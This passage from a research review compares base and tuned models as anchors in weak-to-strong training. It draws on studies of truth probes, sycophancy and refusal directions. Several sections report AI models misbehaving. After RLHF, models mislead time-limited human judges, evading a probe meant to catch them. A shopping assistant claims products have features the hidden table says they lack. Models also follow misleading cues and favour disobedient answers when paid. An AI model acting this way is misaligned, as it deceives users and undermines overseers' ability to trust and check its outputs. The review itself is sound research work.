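Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They showed each model four labelled examples and then a simple statement, such as one that places a city in a country. They computed the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. These are some of the results for the tuned Llama, where the steering effect is the share of the largest possible change in its true-or-false answers:

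| Statements | Probe accuracy, tuned direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, tuned direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction works about as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own. The same method gave a different result for refusal. The tuned Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. The method can therefore detect a change when post-training makes one.

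The tuned model could separate true from false along the same direction as the base model and still have moved a particular misconception from the false side to the true side. Du and colleagues tested statements about topics such as cities and inventors, where raters have little reason to prefer a wrong answer. Their result makes a wholesale change in how the model represents truth unlikely, but it doesn't rule out changes in what the model believes about claims that people find flattering or familiar.

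Some evidence suggests that post-training changes how models represent falsehoods told to please. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then tested whether they could detect answers that a model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen dishonest one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.59 in the tuned version with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 in the tuned version with 70 billion.

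A single probe trained on all kinds of statements together, including sycophantic answers, worked well on every kind in the larger tuned model. The model therefore still represents the difference between an honest answer and a sycophantic one, but a probe trained on plain facts mostly misses it. A developer who wants to catch errors made to please people can't rely on a probe trained only on statements about cities.

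### Confidence that survives tuning

Confidence also has directions inside a network. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models how confident they were, using 11 prompts that encouraged more or less confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind low stated confidence from those behind high stated confidence, then averaged over questions. They then added or subtracted the base model's direction in the tuned model:

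| Tuned model | Stated confidence, steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence may be a readout failure, in which the model has the right signal but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Their evidence for the signal is a second probe, which predicts how often a model will answer a question correctly. In Qwen2.5's base model, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, and its direction was almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence. When they used this probe to decide how far to steer each answer, the calibration error of stated confidence on mathematics fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral.

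The direction that transferred from base to tuned models was the one for stated confidence, so the transfer result is narrower than this conclusion. Miao and Ungar did not test whether the base model's accuracy probe works in a tuned model. BaseCal's linear map recovers much of the base model's calibration from the tuned model's hidden states, which is better evidence that tuning preserves information about accuracy.

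### Seven ways to sway an answer

If the truth direction survives, sycophancy could come from something that post-training adds alongside it. Gupta and colleagues looked for such an addition in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of misleading cue:

- a user's suggested answer
- an irrelevant argument for a wrong option
- a true but irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option
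- worked examples with wrong answers
- examples in which the word "squares" marks the answer
- examples that reward hindsight
- a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen the wrong option

Only the first of these involves a person's opinion, so the study is about susceptibility to cues in general.

By raw counts, four of the base models flipped only 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions. (The exception, Qwen2.5, may owe its behaviour to its pretraining data.) The paper's data also allow a fairer comparison, the number of flips as a share of all the correct answers that a model either kept or gave up for the cue's answer:

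| Family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% | 65% |

The difference is still very large, though for some families it is smaller than the raw counts suggest. It also seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that claims placed before a question usually flipped base models more often than tuned ones. One possible reason is that some of the base models weren't answering the questions. Both versions received identical prompts with an instruction to reply with a single letter, which a base model hasn't learned to follow. On the hindsight examples, all four base models in the table kept exactly 81 answers and flipped none. Such an exact match is unlikely unless the models were giving the same letter every time, in which case no claim could have changed their answers.

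Gupta and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the base models. Since most of these rarely flipped, they used a protocol that borrows labels from the tuned model:

1. Record which prompts made the tuned model flip and which it resisted.
2. Give the base model the same prompts and save its activations.
3. Compute a direction in the base model that separates the two groups, and test it on a dataset left out of the calculation.
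4. Repeat this with the misleading cues removed, in case the tuned model simply flips on harder questions.

The difference between the two results is the part of the signal that comes from the cue. It was 0.01 to 0.09 AUROC in the four base models, while in the tuned models the bias directions beat random ones by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues describe the signal in the tuned models as three to five times as strong as in the base models. They also steered the tuned models by subtracting the bias direction, which corrected 7% to 20% of the cue-induced errors and preserved at least 90% of the correct answers. Subtracting a random direction corrected under 5% of the errors.

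The three- to fivefold figure probably overstates the difference. The base model's figure subtracts the result for prompts without cues, while the tuned model's subtracts only chance. The labels also describe the tuned model's behaviour, which its own activations should predict better than another model's. A base model that tended to follow cues just as strongly, but on different questions, would score poorly on this test.

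The base models' signal also varied with the type of cue. It was 0.17 above the control when the cue was a user's suggested answer, compared with an average of 0.03 for five of the other cues. This fits the finding that base models already respond to claims in the prompt.

The tuned models had no single direction for giving in to a cue. The directions for following a user's suggestion and for following a fake earlier answer attributed to the assistant had a cosine similarity of only −0.25 to 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A developer therefore can't expect to undo the effects of approval training on a tuned anchor by removing one "approval" direction. Because these directions only predict whether a model will follow a cue, they don't show whether training on approval has changed what it believes without one.

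### When nobody has stated an opinion

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF on tasks where the user expressed no view. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within a time limit. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. When the reward model was built for question answering, people accepted 41% of the answers from before RLHF and 65% of those from after, on questions the model got wrong both times.

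Wen and colleagues then tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model with a deliberately planted flaw. On the RLHF models, it did little better than guessing. The models may not have represented their answers as wrong, in which case there was nothing to detect. But the probe's direction came from a question about whether the AI was helpful, so it may have been the wrong probe to use.

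Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared beliefs and claims more directly. An AI shopping assistant had a table of product features that the customer couldn't see, and the table showed whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the shares of cases in which Llama-3-8B told the customer that it did:

| What the table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
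| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's belief, Liang and colleagues asked it a neutral multiple-choice question and took the probability of its answer. Their index of indifference to truth is $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that RLHF reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

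This result supports the view that training on approval mainly changes what a model says, with two reservations. The facts were in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the model had read a table correctly, not whether RLHF had altered its knowledge of the world. The "belief" was also an output. The second reservation is encouraging for an anchor, however, because it suggests that some outputs are less affected than others. A developer who gets a tuned model's probabilities by asking a neutral question may avoid much of the distortion in its sales talk without looking inside the network.

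Models can also become less accurate on neutral questions after RLHF. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and found that accuracy fell by an average of 25% after the full RLHF process. Most of the drop came from SFT, so rewards for approval can't be the main cause. The lower scores also don't show whether the models' internal estimates changed or only their answers.

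### Training that reaches beliefs

Fine-tuning can change a model's internal estimate of truth, and how much depends on the kind of training. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested it on false claims those people would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light. They compared SFT on 300 in-character answers with a longer process that used DPO and then fine-tuned the model on the character's descriptions of itself. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely.

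| Training | Shift in truth score (0 = false, 1 = true) | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, and its truth score covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The model trained by SFT still defended 65% of true statements from the character's era, which makes its withdrawal of the false ones more convincing. It seems to have learned to speak as Darwin without adopting his errors, while the other two kinds of training seem to have changed what the model believes.

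None of this training used human approval, but the results weaken any general claim that post-training changes only what a model says. *The Value Axis* (2026) gives another example. Using DPO to teach models to choose a particular word also moved that word along an internal direction linked to the models' confidence that they were on the right track, although the training never targeted that direction. The change carried over to ordinary sentences. Preference training can therefore change a model's internal assessment of its own work as well as its choice of words.

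### Output anchors and representation anchors

A KL penalty is an output anchor because it compares the two models' probabilities for each answer. If approval has changed the tuned model's answers, the penalty passes the change on, whether or not the model still represents the truth internally. A representation anchor compares activations instead. A developer could penalise only changes along the truth direction $t$:

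$$\text{label loss} + \mu \,\bigl[t \cdot (h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{anchor}})\bigr]^2$$

Here μ sets the penalty's strength. If statements fall at similar points along $t$ in base and tuned models, the choice of model matters much less for this penalty than for an output anchor. This is an inference from the probing results, since Du and colleagues did not train a student with either kind of anchor. It applies only to the truth direction. A penalty on all activations would still depend on the choice of model, because post-training changes other directions, such as the one for refusal.

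Unlike an output anchor, a representation anchor could let a student learn to give the supervisor's wrong answers while its activations along $t$ stay unchanged. This would reproduce the gap between belief and statement that the anchor was meant to avoid.

One solution is to use the probe's score, converted to a probability, as the anchor. In the earlier example, claim B is false, but with the tuned anchor the student gave it a 0.95 probability of being true despite a correct weak label. If a calibrated probe on the tuned model's activations gave the claim 0.60 instead of 0.98, the student would end up at 0.39 and correctly judge it false.

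The probe has to be accurate enough to justify this. Even on Du and colleagues' simple general facts, it was wrong almost one time in five. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. That would be a serious problem for an anchor. Popular misconceptions are common in pretraining text, so a probe that tracks how often a claim is made would make the same mistakes as human raters in either model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes are more fragile than researchers had assumed, and that earlier ones failed even on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

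A probe can also succeed without showing what a model believes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe perfectly recovered a concealed secret that was written in the model's instructions. The paper warns that the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the input, which wouldn't show that the model still held a working belief. Detecting falsehoods also differs from making a model favor the truth. In Ying and colleagues' steering test, steering with the direction that best detected falsehoods of every kind slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers.

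Developers also face an open choice about where to place the anchor. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) swapped activations between a base model and its preference-tuned version and found that only a few layers were linked to gains in reward. If that holds more widely, a developer could take the anchor's activations from layers that preference tuning has barely affected, but those layers might not represent truth most clearly.

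The student's own training can also make the probe outdated. In Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned Llama model, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original. A student that changed this much could satisfy a penalty along the old direction while representing truth along a new one. The developer would therefore need to refit the probe during training and check it against statements known to be true or false.

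## What goes wrong when a base model is the anchor?

Truth probes are fragile, so most developers will anchor a student to another model's output probabilities. A base model's output probabilities are predictions about text, and treating them as beliefs about the world causes problems that mostly don't arise with a tuned model.

### Getting an answer from a base model

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so developers usually measure its belief by forced choice. They end the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:", read the probability of each permitted label as the next token, and rescale those probabilities to sum to 1. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.06 and "false" 0.02, its belief that the statement is true is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75.

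The remaining 0.92 still matters in a KL penalty. Let $m$ be the total probability that the anchor gives to the permitted labels. If the student always answers with one of them, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{anchor}) = \log\tfrac{1}{m} + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{rescaled anchor})$$

With $m = 0.08$, answering in the required form adds 2.53 to the student's penalty. The added amount is the same for both answers, but it pushes the student back towards continuing the text. Computing the penalty over only the labels removes it.

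Yao and colleagues used forced choice for all their models, then let each one keep writing to check whether the letter it wrote matched its most probable letter. The two matched in at least 98.5% of cases, except for two base models. Mistral's base model wrote no letter on up to a tenth of the four-option prompts, and Qwen2.5's sometimes wrote none on one dataset. Forced choice therefore works well on short multiple-choice questions, even for base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

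A base model works less well as the anchor when the prompt is unusual. Gupta and colleagues put a misleading argument before some questions and kept only the cases in which a model first answered correctly, then either stayed with that answer or switched to the suggested one. The tuned Llama-3.1 produced 1,351 such cases, while its base model produced 41 and OLMo-2's base model produced none. Gupta and colleagues explain that most base models rarely gave a recognisable answer letter on these prompts.

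A forced choice also reflects preferences unrelated to the question, such as a bias toward the letter A. Let $c$ be the log-odds that come from an answer's content and $b$ the log-odds that come from the bias toward A. The measured log-odds are $c + b$ when the answer is listed as A and $c - b$ when it is listed as B, so their average is $c$. If the two measurements are 1.5 and −0.3, the first gives a belief of 0.82 and the second 0.43. Their average, 0.6, gives a belief of 0.65.

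Letter preferences can be large enough to mislead researchers. When Yang and colleagues steered a model along a direction they had linked to sycophancy, its preference between A and B shifted by about 3.5 log-odds, and the sign of the steering determined which letter gained. The sycophantic answer became less likely with either sign, so the steering had mostly changed which letter the model preferred. Yao and colleagues rotated the options so that each letter was correct equally often. This balances the preference over a whole dataset, but an anchor has to supply a belief about every question, so it needs both orders for each one.

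True-or-false labels need a different correction, because a model may assign a higher probability to the word "true" regardless of the statement. The developer can ask the model about the statement and its negation, then take half the difference between the two log-odds. This works only if the model handles negation properly.

| Step | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only the permitted labels | Replies that never reach an answer | Beliefs based on a tiny share of the model's probability |
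| Adding up variants of a label, such as "A" with and without a space before it | Probability split between tokens that mean the same | Preferences for one label |
| Using both orders of the options | Preferences for a letter or position | Preferences for the wording of an option |
| Averaging over several templates | Dependence on one phrasing | Errors that every phrasing produces |
| Putting worked examples in the prompt | Uncertainty about the task and the form of the answer | Mistakes in the examples |

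A developer who lacks correct answers for the worked examples might use weak labels instead, and the anchor could then pick up the supervisor's mistakes before training begins. When Gupta and colleagues used worked examples with wrong answers, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B changed 45% of its correct answers to the one the examples pointed to, while the tuned version changed 12%. Real weak labels are mostly right, so they should do less harm, but a few human-checked answers would be safer.

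Combining two orders with four templates takes eight passes through the model per question, but each pass produces only one token. If the anchor is frozen, the developer can compute its answer probabilities once, before training. However, the method requires a short list of permitted answers. If the student writes whole replies instead, the anchor has to score every token, and a reply can score well either because it is true or because it resembles ordinary writing.

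### Errors copied from human text

Even a perfect text predictor would repeat popular misconceptions, because people write them. One way to picture this is to treat the prediction as an average over the kinds of author who might have written the text:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k P(\text{author } k \mid \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{author } k)$$

Suppose 70% of the texts that raise some question come from casual writers, who give the popular but wrong answer 80% of the time, and 30% come from specialists, who give it 5% of the time. A base model should give the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575. If the prompt reads like a textbook and raises the specialists' share to 90%, the probability falls to 0.125. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so a developer who anchors a student to one of these numbers is also choosing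 which mix of writers the anchor reflects.

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the influence of internet text. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-30B, an early base model, to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction. They trained each copy on one kind of task and tested it on another, using 69 such pairs of tasks. Some copies generalized impressively, including one trained to judge Python programs that was 84% accurate on American history.

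In other tests, after training on ordinary instructions, the model favoured disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and favoured answers containing common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues compared it with a baseline that picks whichever response the untrained model rates as more probable text. The trained model agreed with the baseline on 70% of the test examples but was right on only 66%, and it was much more likely to fail where the baseline failed.

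One explanation Clymer and colleagues considered is that the model learned to prefer probable text because that rule worked on its training examples. If so, it should have followed the baseline more closely when the baseline had been accurate on those examples, but the correlation was only 0.2. They think it more likely that features common in pretraining text, such as whether a response sounds like a helpful person, are easier to learn, though they call the evidence for this weak.

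If the study's conclusions are correct, a student that starts from a base model already tends to make that model's mistakes, and a base anchor would make them harder to correct. However, the study is old, and many of its tests were designed to expose this weakness. It also examined models that judge responses rather than write them.

A tuned anchor avoids these errors only if post-training has corrected them. *More RLHF, More Trust?* reports a fall in TruthfulQA accuracy, which shows that post-training doesn't always do so. Preference tuning can leave misconceptions in place when raters don't penalise them, and can strengthen those that raters share.

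A base anchor is least useful for filtering out misconceptions when people supply the labels, because the base model may reproduce the same misconceptions. If the base model assigns a misconception a probability of 0.575 and the weak label assigns it 0.7, the product rule with λ = 1 raises the student's probability to 0.76. A prompt that implies an expert author would help. If it lowered the base model's probability to 0.125, the student's would fall to 0.25. But the developer has to apply the same prompt to every question without knowing which ones involve a misconception.

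### Losing what post-training added

Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, in some cases, correct a user who is wrong. A KL penalty towards the base model penalises all of this as drift. Suppose a tuned starting model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and its base model would refuse 10% of the time. With the base model as the reference, a student that keeps refusing at the tuned model's rate incurs a penalty of 2.16 nats on each such prompt, which falls to zero only if it refuses as rarely as the base model. With the tuned model as the reference, there is no penalty for continuing to refuse. Hu and colleagues' merged models lost much of their safety training after a small step towards the base model, which suggests that this behaviour is easy to lose.

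The best evidence that a tuned reference can protect such behaviour comes from 2025, when Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of teaching a model something narrow without changing how it behaves elsewhere. They ran two experiments:

| | Medical advice | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-8B | A tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters |
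| Training data | Harmful medical advice | Greatest-common-divisor problems, including some where the user proposes an answer that is always right |
| Unwanted side effect | Harmful answers on other subjects | Confirming wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine |
| Protective examples | About 300 helpful, honest and harmless responses | Corrections of users' mistakes about capital cities |
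| Most successful methods | KL penalty and DPO | Gradient projection, with a KL penalty and a penalty on changes in activations also promising |

The KL penalty kept the student close to the starting model, but only on the protective examples, which made up less than a quarter of the training data. Gradient projection instead removes the part of each training update that would also affect those examples. In the medical experiment, a judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and Azarbal and colleagues counted anything below 80 as misaligned, because the original Qwen3-8B never scored below that.

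Adding the protective examples to the training data failed in the medical experiment, and general behaviour became slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty worked better with the same examples, probably because the model hadn't written those responses itself. Ordinary training on them teaches the model their style, while the penalty uses the same text to keep the model's probabilities from changing.

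These experiments support using a tuned anchor to preserve good behaviour, but provide much less evidence about whether it makes a student more accurate. They always used the starting model as the reference and never compared it with a base model. In the medical experiment, success at the task meant giving bad advice, whereas a weak-to-strong student should avoid learning the errors in its labels. The mathematics experiment is closer to the weak-to-strong setting. Every answer in its training data was correct, but the model still learned to agree with users because agreeing had always been right. However, results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

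With every method, the model also lost some of the new skill in exchange for better behaviour, and the protection was narrow. Only corrections of wrong greatest-common-divisor answers stopped the model from confirming such answers. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a toy task where a model had learned to name a colour for each combination of a word and a point. After they reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, the model's accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category mostly restored accuracy on that word alone, although adding a single random string recovered much of the lost accuracy on other random strings.

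Safe LoRA restricts training using the difference between the tuned model's weights and the base model's, on the assumption that this difference represents good behaviour. It did badly in the mathematics experiment. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the difference captures things like refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, which post-training probably weakens. A penalty for moving away from the tuned model would preserve its sycophancy along with its refusals.

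A developer can limit the damage from a base anchor by applying the penalty only to the labelling task. A student choosing between "true" and "false" has no harmful request to refuse, so the penalty doesn't directly reward it for abandoning refusals. Indirect effects are still possible, since training on arithmetic changed how Gemma answered questions about capital cities. Another option is to start the student from the base model too, and post-train it afterwards. The student then has no post-trained behaviour to lose during weak-to-strong training, although the later post-training could change what it has learned.

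### Base models that have already seen instructions

A base model can be trained on instructions during mid-training, before any post-training. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes mid-training data as unlabelled text, usually from a particular domain, but developers' own reports describe it quite differently.

In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, instruction data makes up 6.1% of the 100 billion tokens, written-out reasoning about 8.3% and synthetic questions and answers another 13.9%. The instruction data includes 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3's SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of an intermediate mix with the instructions and reasoning and one without. Including them improved scores on every group of base-model tests, raising the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the overall average from 48.8 to 50.7.

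Some developers introduce this material even earlier. *K2-V2* (2025) used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, to write questions and answers about web documents, and appended them to those documents for pretraining. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of the 36 trillion tokens in its pretraining data, including question-answering and instructions. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes furthest, training models from scratch on synthetic instructions and answers, so they never have a stage at which they only continue ordinary text.

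Human approval may also have shaped some of this data. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used tuned Qwen2 models to score the pretraining text for quality and to set how much of each subject to include. It also generated synthetic text with two tuned models and filtered it with reward models, including a general-purpose one. If that general reward model was trained on human preferences, those preferences influenced the base model before any post-training, and a base anchor would remove only part of the approval term.

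Qwen2.5-7B is also the exception in Gupta and colleagues' study of misleading cues. Its base model switched to the suggested answer in 5,580 cases and its tuned model in 3,677, while the other base models switched in 11 to 280. Their counts for each kind of cue give these rates, as a share of the correct answers that the model either kept or gave up for the suggested one:

| Cue | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B tuned |
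|---|---|---|
| A fake earlier answer from the assistant | 95% | 28% |
| An irrelevant argument | 92% | 67% |
| Worked examples with wrong answers | 45% | 12% |
| Examples in which the word "squares" marks the answer | 41% | 27% |
| A true but irrelevant fact | 31% | 14% |
| A user's suggestion | 25% | 13% |

Gupta and colleagues mention the data from tuned models as a possible cause but say they can't test this with their comparison. A proper test would require training two base models on the same text, except that only one training set would include the data from tuned models.

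Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 was the only base model in the study that consistently answered the questions. It produced 10,248 usable cases, while the other four produced between 1,437 and 3,987. This would fit Yao and colleagues' results, in which base models nearly always gave a letter and usually flipped more often than their tuned versions. Qwen2.5 may show how a base model behaves once it has learned to answer in the required form. The largest effect in the table is consistent with this, since a text predictor should assign a high probability to a speaker repeating an answer they have just chosen. In that case, the instruction data would have taught Qwen2.5 to answer, and its tendency to follow cues would come from ordinary text.

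The jump in sycophancy that Huang and Cai found early in Olmo 3's mid-training may also be evidence that instruction data contributes to sycophancy, but the mix contained much besides instructions. When a base model gives in to the user, it tends to do so on different questions from its tuned version. In twelve lineages with pretraining checkpoints, Huang and Cai's measure of the similarity between the two patterns stayed below 0.15 for every base model except OLMo-2 13B, where it was 0.33.

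Instruction data also makes a base model's beliefs easier to read, which is useful in an anchor. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. In a small trial, this raised MMLU accuracy to 58.8%, from 55.6% with training on web pages alone. A developer who uses a base model trained without instruction data gives up some of that accuracy and has to work harder to get answers.

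Truly raw base models are becoming scarce. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's old davinci-002 as relatively clean, but warns that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from other models' output. An early checkpoint of a recent model is a more capable alternative to davinci-002. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reports that the consortium OpenEuroLLM released its base model in December 2026 with earlier checkpoints, training logs and the data for the main training phase. The consortium had yet to release the data for the final phase, when other developers often add instructions.

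Developers don't always release base weights, which is mainly an obstacle for outside researchers, since a company that anchors its own model already has every checkpoint. Alibaba released base versions of Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but it published only benchmark scores, not weights, for the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks the release of base weights and base training data separately, lists base versions of Olmo 3, the Swiss model Apertus, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Chinese model YuLan-Mini.

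### Checking a candidate anchor

A developer can test for most of these problems before training, and should run the same tests on the tuned model to make the comparison fair.

1. **Does it answer?** Record how much probability goes to the permitted labels, then let the model write its answer and see whether the two agree. A low flip rate means nothing if the model was giving the same letter every time.
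2. **Does the answer depend on the question?** Swap the options, negate the statements and change the template. Then leave the question out altogether, because any preference that remains comes from the prompt.
3. **Does it share the supervisor's mistakes?** Give both models the same questions with known answers, including some about popular misconceptions. If the supervisor gets 30 out of 100 wrong and the anchor gets 15 of those wrong too, the anchor can help with at most the other 15. The questions should be new. Ettinger and colleagues found entire benchmark test sets in some mid-training data, and an anchor that has memorised the answers will look better than it is.
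4. **Does it follow cues?** Add a wrong suggestion, a fake earlier answer and a neutral mention of an option as a control.
5. **What did it see before post-training?** Read the technical report and, where the developer has released one, run the same tests on a checkpoint from before mid-training. A model that writes chat-formatting markers unprompted has probably trained on conversations, but their absence proves little. Ettinger and colleagues removed the markers from Olmo 3's instruction data after a trial in which the base model kept producing them and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49% to 0.
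6. **What does the student lose?** If the student starts from a tuned model, train it briefly with each anchor and compare its refusals, instruction-following and corrections of users' mistakes with the starting model's, including on subjects far from the task.

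## What have weak-to-strong experiments found with base and tuned models?

Literature searches have found no experiment that compares base and tuned models, as students or as anchors, on the same weak labels. Most weak-to-strong experiments use a base model throughout and vary something else. They show what a base model can do as a student or as a source of labels, but give only indirect evidence about whether a tuned model would do better.

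### Base students in the original experiments

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family for all their language experiments, partly because the family spans seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. This range let them study very large gaps between supervisor and student. They also assume that future base models will be highly capable but have no long-term goals, and so no motive to deceive their developers. This assumption suggests that a base model is a safer starting point, but not that it is a more accurate one, and they say it still needs testing.

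| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through a chain of intermediate models |
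| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on chat text, and stopping early |

The base students did worst at predicting people's preferences, a task where a tuned student might have an advantage. The results of one remedy support this idea. Before using any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained the base models to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies, without showing them which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the model that set the ceiling received the same extra training. The step resembles SFT, except that the text included bad replies as well as good ones. The base models may therefore have done poorly partly because they were unfamiliar with chat, which post-training also fixes. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the replies,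 so the text may have taught the students more than what chat looks like.

Some students in the chess experiment did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. Their supervisors were so weak that training on the labels replaced better moves with worse ones. Anchoring these students to the base model might have preserved some of the better moves.

Burns and colleagues also tried a form of the product rule, with the weak label multiplied by the student's own probability as the training target. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the confidence loss. Stronger weight decay, restricting training to small (low-rank) updates and averaging weights during training all failed to help. These were brief trials. The researchers suggest the constraints didn't help because the students were bad at imitating the weak models' mistakes, which left little imitation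 to prevent. Constraints could matter more when the mistakes are easy to imitate.

Two further experiments suggest that students improve less on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors are easy to imitate. In the first, the researchers trained simple classifiers on weak labels that were equally accurate but had different patterns of error. The student barely improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, but was much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random. In the second, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak label as the user's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

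Training rewarded the student for repeating the label stated in the added sentence, so the result measures how easily a model learns to copy rather than how sycophantic it is. It shows that starting from a base model gives little protection when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to predict. Mistakes that please people may be especially easy for a tuned model to predict, because it was trained on what people like. A good base model might predict them almost as well, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing.

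### Letting a base model label its own data

A stronger argument for base models comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, who remove the weak supervisor altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that a base model finds most coherent, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

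$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

The sum is large when the model can easily guess each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one idea, such as whether a solution is correct. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to guess. The second term discourages this by counting contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that both have the label "true". The search works as follows:

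1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the base model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and gradually declines.

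With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. The search can therefore escape bad early labels, and it can revisit any example later.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the resulting labels, using 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They compared them with the same models trained on true or human labels, and on labels from GPT-4o, a tuned model:

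| Task | Accuracy, true or human labels | Accuracy, GPT-4o labels | Accuracy, ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% (true) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (true) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% (true) | 77.0% | 79.7% |
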